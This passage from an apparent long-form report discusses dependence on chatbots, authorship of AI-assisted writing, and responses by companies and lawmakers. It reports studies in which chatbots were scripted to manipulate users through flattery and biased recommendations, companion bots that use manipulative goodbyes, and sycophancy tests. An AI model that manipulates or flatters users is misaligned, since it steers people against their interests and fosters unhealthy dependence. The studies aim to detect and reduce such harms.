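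Newspapers gave more attention to the brain recordings, which showed weaker connections between regions in people using ChatGPT. A critique by Milan Stankovic and colleagues questions the sample size and the EEG analysis, and points to inconsistencies in the reported results. The claim that the effect persists is especially weak. It rests on a fourth session, to which only 18 people returned, when nine former ChatGPT users wrote without it for the first time in the study. The people they were compared with had already practised this three times. Less brain activity during a task also isn't damage.

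The results on quoting and ownership are easier to believe, because they are unsurprising and need no complicated analysis. But it is puzzling that only six of the 18 people using a search engine claimed full ownership of their essays, fewer than in the ChatGPT group, though none of the 18 disowned theirs. People may feel that they share ownership of an essay with any source they borrowed from, human or machine.

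Contributing more seems to restore some of the feeling of ownership. In experiments by Nikhita Joshi and Daniel Vogel, people either wrote short stories themselves or wrote prompts from which an AI produced the story. Those who had to write longer prompts felt more ownership, and their comments suggest they thought harder about the plot. The increase in ownership levelled off once the prompt was nearly as long as the story.

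People may sign work that doesn't feel like theirs, which Fiona Draxler and colleagues call the "AI ghostwriter effect". Participants in their research did not feel they owned text an AI had generated for them, but often presented themselves as its author without mentioning the AI. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't normally make someone the author of what an AI produces, though people can own the copyright in what they add to it.

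### Two writers with the same story

In this invented example, Paul and Marian each plan a 2,000-word story about two brothers clearing out their late father's garage. They use the same chatbot.

Paul types in the plot, regenerates until he has 30 drafts and picks the one he likes best. The drafts total 60,000 words, which take four hours to read at 250 words a minute. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 30 should be about two standard deviations above the average draft, so he could end up with a very good story if he can recognise it. If his opinion of a draft correlates only 0.5 with its quality, his expected gain falls to about one standard deviation, which a perfect judge would get from four drafts.

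Marian writes her own draft in an evening, and it is worse than most of Paul's. She asks the chatbot for the draft's two biggest weaknesses. It replies that the younger brother's anger has no cause until the last page, and that the scene where the brothers sort a jar of screws is too slow. She agrees about the anger and moves a phone call to the beginning. She keeps the scene with the screws because she wanted it to be slow. After another revision, she gives the story to a friend who reads a lot.

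The table applies the five tests of productive struggle from the previous section.

| Test | Paul | Marian |
|---|---|---|
| Does feedback show what to change? | Only if he works out why he rejects a draft | Yes. She hears which part fails and why |
| Does ability grow? | His taste might. His prose gets no practice | Yes, if her next first draft is better |
| Does difficulty match skill? | Partly. Most drafts are easy to reject, and the last two are hard to tell apart | Usually. She can ask about one scene or the whole plot |
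| Who makes the decisions that matter? | He chooses the plot and the winner, and the model chooses nearly every sentence | She does, including which advice to ignore |
| Is there an outside standard? | Not until somebody else reads it | Her friend, and the chatbot if it isn't flattering her |

None of this makes Marian's story better than Paul's. If they each need something for Friday's staff newsletter, Paul's method may be the sensible one. The difference would show later, if both had to write a story without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) makes this argument about programmers, two of whom can produce the same AI-assisted work though only one has acquired the skill. The study followed 10,419 users of a programming website where nobody enforces a ban on AI, and compared them with the entry lists for international contests that forbid AI and supervise contestants in person.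 The patterns are consistent with those contests admitting people who practise alongside AI and excluding those who let it replace practice. No comparable study exists for fiction.

Either writer could also become more like the other. If Paul noted what was wrong with each draft and rewrote his prompt to fix it, he would get feedback and make more of the decisions. If Marian asked the chatbot to rewrite every weak passage and pasted in the results, her story would soon be mostly the chatbot's. Neither could tell from how absorbed they felt which way they were working, since dark flow can feel much like ordinary flow.

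Marian's way of working also seems uncommon, at least among students. At the University of Maryland, 73.8% of requests to the study assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

### Selecting and directing are skills too

Paul could fairly object that this comparison treats writing sentences as the real work. A wedding photographer may take 2,000 pictures and deliver 300, and we still credit the photographer with them. A film director doesn't have to act, light the set or hold the camera. If taste and direction are enough for authorship in these cases, it seems arbitrary to deny authorship to someone who directs a language model.

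This objection defeats any rule that people must do the hard part by hand. But photographers do more than choose. They move, wait for the light and change the lens because of what was wrong with the last shot. A director who asks for another take usually tells the actor what to do differently. Pressing regenerate is like asking for another take without saying what to change. Stanley Kubrick was famous for doing something close to that, but he also wrote or co-wrote most of his scripts and decided where the camera went.

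Some professionals already regard directing AI as work in its own right. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers about what AI lets them do that they couldn't before. In it, 45% described doing familiar work faster, 36.9% described work that had been beyond their reach, and 12.4% described new kinds of work, mostly building and directing AI agents. Some had written down standards they used to apply by instinct so that the AI could follow them, which takes a good deal of thought. The study also concludes that AI can supply skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so developers have to provide the missing judgement.

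It is less clear where that judgement will come from if people stop doing the work themselves. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people with AI fell furthest behind at spotting errors, which is the skill a supervisor of AI most needs. But people don't always have to make a thing to judge it. Plenty of good editors have never written a novel, and the students in Kornell and Bjork's experiment learned to recognise an artist's style just by looking at paintings. Those students were told who had painted each picture, though, while Paul has to judge his 30 drafts without being told which is best.

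On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had guided the approach until, in words quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. A person directed the work and an AI did much of the hardest part, and the result was one of the greatest achievements in the history of mathematics. The fact that no human worked out every line does not diminish it.

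The computer check made it safe for Alpöge to hand over so much to the AI, because it would catch errors that Alpöge might miss when tired or too fond of the idea. Programmers' automated tests are a weaker check, since they catch only the faults somebody thought to test for. Paul has no such check, so the quality of his story is limited by how well he can judge the drafts.

Lean also checks only whether a proof is correct, so mathematicians who want to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true still have to study the argument. A slightly shorter version, at 76,000 lines, appeared five days later.

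## What reduces dependence without losing the benefits?

Paul could switch to Marian's way of working whenever he wanted, but someone who has deleted Replika four times and keeps reinstalling it needs more than the wish to change. It is hard to help that person without taking much away from Ruth, who got a calmer evening and a better speech from similar software. Halving everyone's use would be a poor result if most of the lost hours were useful.

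Users, companies and lawmakers have all tried ways to reduce dependence. Researchers have tested few of these measures and have rarely checked whether people became less dependent.

### What people have tried themselves

In 79 of the Reddit entries Shen and colleagues collected, people said whether a strategy they had tried had helped. The table shows the most common strategies. The figures for substitutes appear to cover only people hooked on roleplay.

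| Strategy | Helpful | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting down or quitting | 13 | 15 |
| Substitute activities and hobbies | 18 | 1 |
| Making real connections (companion users) | 4 | 0 |
| Making real connections (roleplayers) | 0 | 3 |

The successful substitutes kept part of what people had liked about the chatbot. People who had roleplayed with chatbots wrote their own stories, drew, or roleplayed with other humans instead. One former user suggested picking a hobby that suited your characters, so someone who had invented chefs might try new recipes. Deleting the app does nothing about the wish to make things up, which may be why quitting without a substitute often failed.

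Friends helped people who had wanted a companion, but they won't necessarily replace an imaginary world for someone who misses one. If the type of use made no difference, all four successes would fall among the four companion users only about one time in 35. That is suggestive, but the researchers compared several strategies, and each added comparison makes it more likely that one will look striking by chance.

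These numbers are tiny, come from people who chose to post, and probably make substitutes look better than they are. Shen and colleagues recorded only one strategy per entry, so a person who deleted the app and then made new friends could count as a success for friendship but not for quitting. And someone who took up drawing, got bored and went back to the chatbot has little reason to post about the drawing.

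### Rules for creative work

People whose problem is weak work rather than compulsive use may need only a few habits. The habits below follow from evidence in earlier sections, but no known study has tested them on writers.

| Rule | Why it might help |
|---|---|
| Write a rough draft before opening the chatbot | You make the main decisions and find out which part is hard |
| Stop after four replies, then change the prompt | On the bell-curve estimate, four replies give nearly three quarters of the gain from eight |
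| Ask what is weak, not for a rewrite | You still have to fix it |
| Do an occasional piece without AI | You find out whether you are improving |

The closest evidence on starting alone is mixed. Trying a problem first helped Kapur and Roll's students, but Fischer, Rau and Rilke's students gained more from AI when they didn't have to read on their own first. Prior knowledge may explain the difference. A student who has never heard of gene editing could waste half an hour working alone, but Marian already knew her two brothers, so she had something to draft.

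### Warnings during a conversation

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) asked 150 Americans to plan a week in Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to manipulate them ten times, for example by praising a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. A second AI model read every exchange, and in two of the five groups an animated dog barked when the model detected manipulation.

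| Help that people received | How often they followed a manipulative suggestion |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| A briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| A briefing, plus writing an example of manipulation | 59.3% |
| A warning they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| A warning they had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning had a statistically significant effect. Among people who got it, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with 50% of those who got no help.

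The researchers had predicted that the written reply would work best because it forces people to stop and think. It didn't differ reliably from either no help or the dismissable warning, so the experiment can't show that writing made the warning worse. But having to write could easily have annoyed people. By the researchers' error counts, the dog barked at about 13 of the chatbot's 28 messages, including nearly four where the script called for no manipulation. People could type any reply, however short, and by the tenth bark some were probably typing whatever would let them continue.

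Participants could also flag messages they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the scripted manipulations. Flattery was the most effective tactic. People followed 77% of the suggestions that came with it and flagged it only 4% of the time. The dismissable warning changed people's choices but didn't make them noticeably better at reporting manipulation.

Choosing a hotel is very different from depending on a chatbot. A similar warning might work against a teaser such as Jessie's "one more thing", because the user faces a definite choice at that moment. But attachment grows over hundreds of messages, most of which contain nothing for a warning system to flag.

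### Reminders, limits and cooler language

Break reminders are easy to add, but there seems to be no published test of whether they reduce dependence on chatbots. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite research showing that people stop noticing repeated warnings, although changing a warning's appearance slows this down. The dog's warnings also referred to the message the person had just read, whereas a reminder that says "time for a break?" every evening gives the user nothing new to consider.

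The evidence on time limits is better for other technology. In 2022, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song reported an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. People who could set their own daily limits spent roughly 16% less time on social media and similar apps. Many people evidently want to use these apps less than they do, and a limit lets them decide in advance. Ruth might have agreed at nine o'clock to stop after four jokes, even though she went on to press the button nine times.

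Limits that people don't choose themselves may work less well. In 2019, China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days. David Zendle and colleagues examined more than seven billion hours of play and in 2023 reported no credible evidence that heavy gaming had fallen. Their records included adults, so they could have missed a fall among children. Children can also borrow a parent's account, which would be just as easy with a chatbot.

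In the best test of less human-like language, a trial by Kirk and colleagues, people relied slightly less on cold versions of a chatbot than on warm ones. They found the cold versions about as helpful but felt much less understood. That seems a good trade for help with a spreadsheet, but feeling understood may be most of the benefit for someone who came to talk about a bereavement.

Users lose almost nothing when a chatbot says a neutral goodbye, and in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people left sooner after one than after any of the manipulative messages. Nobody measured whether neutral goodbyes make people less dependent over months, but companies don't need that evidence to stop their chatbots from describing a character grabbing the user's arm when the user tries to leave.

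Chatbots can also point users towards other people. A chatbot could simply ask Ruth how her sister saw the quarrel, or whether she plans to ring her. A trial could then count how many people made the call. But a chatbot that answers every confession with "have you considered talking to a friend?" would soon become tiresome, and would be cruel to somebody who has just said they have no friends.

### What companies have changed

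OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its memory and receive an alert if the company detects signs of serious distress. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating which users were under 18 to apply extra protections.

OpenAI has also trained ChatGPT to discourage emotional reliance. In October 2025 it estimated that an update had cut the share of replies that broke its guidelines on emotional reliance by about 80%. On a set of difficult test conversations, the new model followed the guidelines 97% of the time, up from 50%. That is a large change in the replies, but OpenAI wrote both the guidelines and the test, and it did not report whether users became less reliant.

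Anthropic restricts Claude to adults. In December 2025, it reported that its newest models scored 70% to 85% lower than an earlier one on internal tests of sycophancy and of encouraging delusions. These tests measure the models' behaviour, not its effects on users.

Character.AI made the most drastic change. It announced in October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat within a month, and limited them in the meantime to a daily allowance that started at two hours and shrank. It offered them other features, such as interactive stories. The change could have helped researchers learn whether teenagers slept better, felt abandoned or moved to another app, but the company doesn't seem to have published any such results.

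### What the laws require

New York and California passed the first American laws aimed at companion chatbots, and California has since passed a much stricter one for minors. China's rules cover adults too.

| Law | In force from | Main rules aimed at dependence | Who can enforce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | A notice at the start, and every three hours, that the user isn't talking to a human | The attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
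| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | For known minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human | Anyone injured by a violation, for at least $1,000 per violation |
| China's interim measures | 15 July 2026 | Measures against addiction, with extra protection for minors and elderly people | Government regulators |
| California's SB 1119 | 1 July 2027 (main rules) | For under-18s, one hour per session and two hours a day by default | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer harm or their parents |

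Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) gives the wording of New York's notice. In BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), the lawmaker Alex Bores hoped the notice would interrupt the process of "developing feelings and emotional attachment". The evidence is not encouraging. Kleinert and colleagues found that people still grew closer to a partner they knew was an AI, and Vera has always known that Teddy is software.

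Three hours is also a long time to wait for a reminder. The participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial grew sadder about losing a chatbot after talking to it for five to ten minutes a day, so they would never have seen one. Someone who talks to Replika for half an hour six times a day might never see one either.

The two states define a companion differently. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, which might let the maker of a general-purpose chatbot argue that the law doesn't apply. California's exemption is narrower. SB 243, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), exempts a bot only if people use it solely for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. ChatGPT probably falls under California's law, since people like Ruth also tell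 it about their families.

Both laws require a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. Starting in July 2027, SB 243 also requires companies to report each year how often they refer people to crisis services. Companies don't have to measure dependence, so those reports won't show whether it has fallen.

### California's limits for minors

California's governor signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Besides the time limits, companies must turn off notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default for under-18s, and only a parent with a linked account can change these settings (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026).

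Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, claiming to have emotions, expressing romantic interest in a child or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

When a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the company can either notify a parent whose account is linked or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. The law is therefore more flexible than Lecher suggests in writing that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects such a threat. If a company knows that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable.

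SB 1119 may also leave California with no required break reminder for minors during the first half of 2027, unless lawmakers change the dates. It deletes SB 243's rules for minors, including the break reminder, without setting a later date for the deletion. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but the new protections start on 1 July 2027.

The daily limit applies to each company separately. A teenager who spends 89 hours a week on one app would have to cut down to 14, but could spend another 14 on a second company's app. If ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, a 16-year-old who uses it for two hours of homework may not be able to ask it about anything else that day.

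### China, the European Union and Britain

China's rules apply to services that imitate human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other departments issued them on 10 April 2026 (Jiang, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, 2026). Companies must carry out safety assessments and take measures against addiction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence among the risks that had become more prominent before the rules took effect.

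The European Union has no comparable law for companion chatbots. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI that manipulates people, or exploits vulnerabilities such as their age, in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026, it has also required companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Neither rule limits how long people can talk to a chatbot. The clearest penalty against a companion app came under privacy law, when Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025, partly because the company failed to check users' ages.

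Britain's Online Safety Act covers some chatbots, such as those on services where users share characters. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's rules on illegal content to other chatbots. Those rules could stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide, but they have little to do with someone who talks to a kind and lawful companion for eight hours a day.

### What restrictions cost

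Adults often spend their evenings in ways that others think are bad for them. Vera is 44, and her view that Teddy has improved her life deserves some weight, even if a psychologist would prefer her to see more friends. The argument for intervening is stronger when people are trying to stop and can't. Limits that users set for themselves help those people without restricting Vera, so they are the best place to start with adults. Companies could offer these limits now, with a delay before users can remove them.

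Children have a weaker claim to be left alone, but they can also lose something when their use is limited. One teenager in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues used bots to replace missing parental guidance. Under SB 1119, only a parent can relax the default limits, so a neglected teenager may have nobody to do it. The law does offer some protection from dangerous parents, since a company can't notify parents about a threat of self-harm if doing so would risk serious harm to the child.

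Isolated people of any age may benefit a lot even if the average benefit is small. One user of a companion app credited it with keeping them alive. A rule that ended conversations at a fixed time could do more harm to that person than it prevented in a hundred others, and that harm would hardly show up in a trial that reported only average loneliness.

Sudden limits can cause distress even when they are sensible. Replika's users mourned when the company removed erotic roleplay, and many of them were adults with other people to turn to. On 1 July 2027, some teenagers in California could lose unlimited time with a companion, their romance with it and its memory of them, all on the same day. Companies could begin earlier, explain what will change and reduce the hours gradually, as Character.AI did for a few weeks. Nobody has tested how slow the reduction should be.

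Protecting minors also requires knowing who they are. Suppose that 100 of an app's 1,000 users are under 18, and software that guesses ages from conversations correctly identifies 90 of them but also flags 5% of the 900 adults, or 45 people. The software would miss ten minors, and a third of the 135 people it flagged would be adults who had to prove their age or accept a child's limits. Proving their age may mean handing over a face scan or an identity document and linking it to an account full of private conversations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive.

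SB 1119 reduces this risk by having companies rely first on an age range from the user's device or app store, so a chatbot company doesn't need to see a passport. A company can also avoid checking ages by giving every user the protections meant for children. That protects privacy, but the company can't lift the default limits for anyone unless it actually knows the person isn't a child. A lonely 70-year-old who refused to give their age would have the same two-hour daily limit as a 14-year-old.
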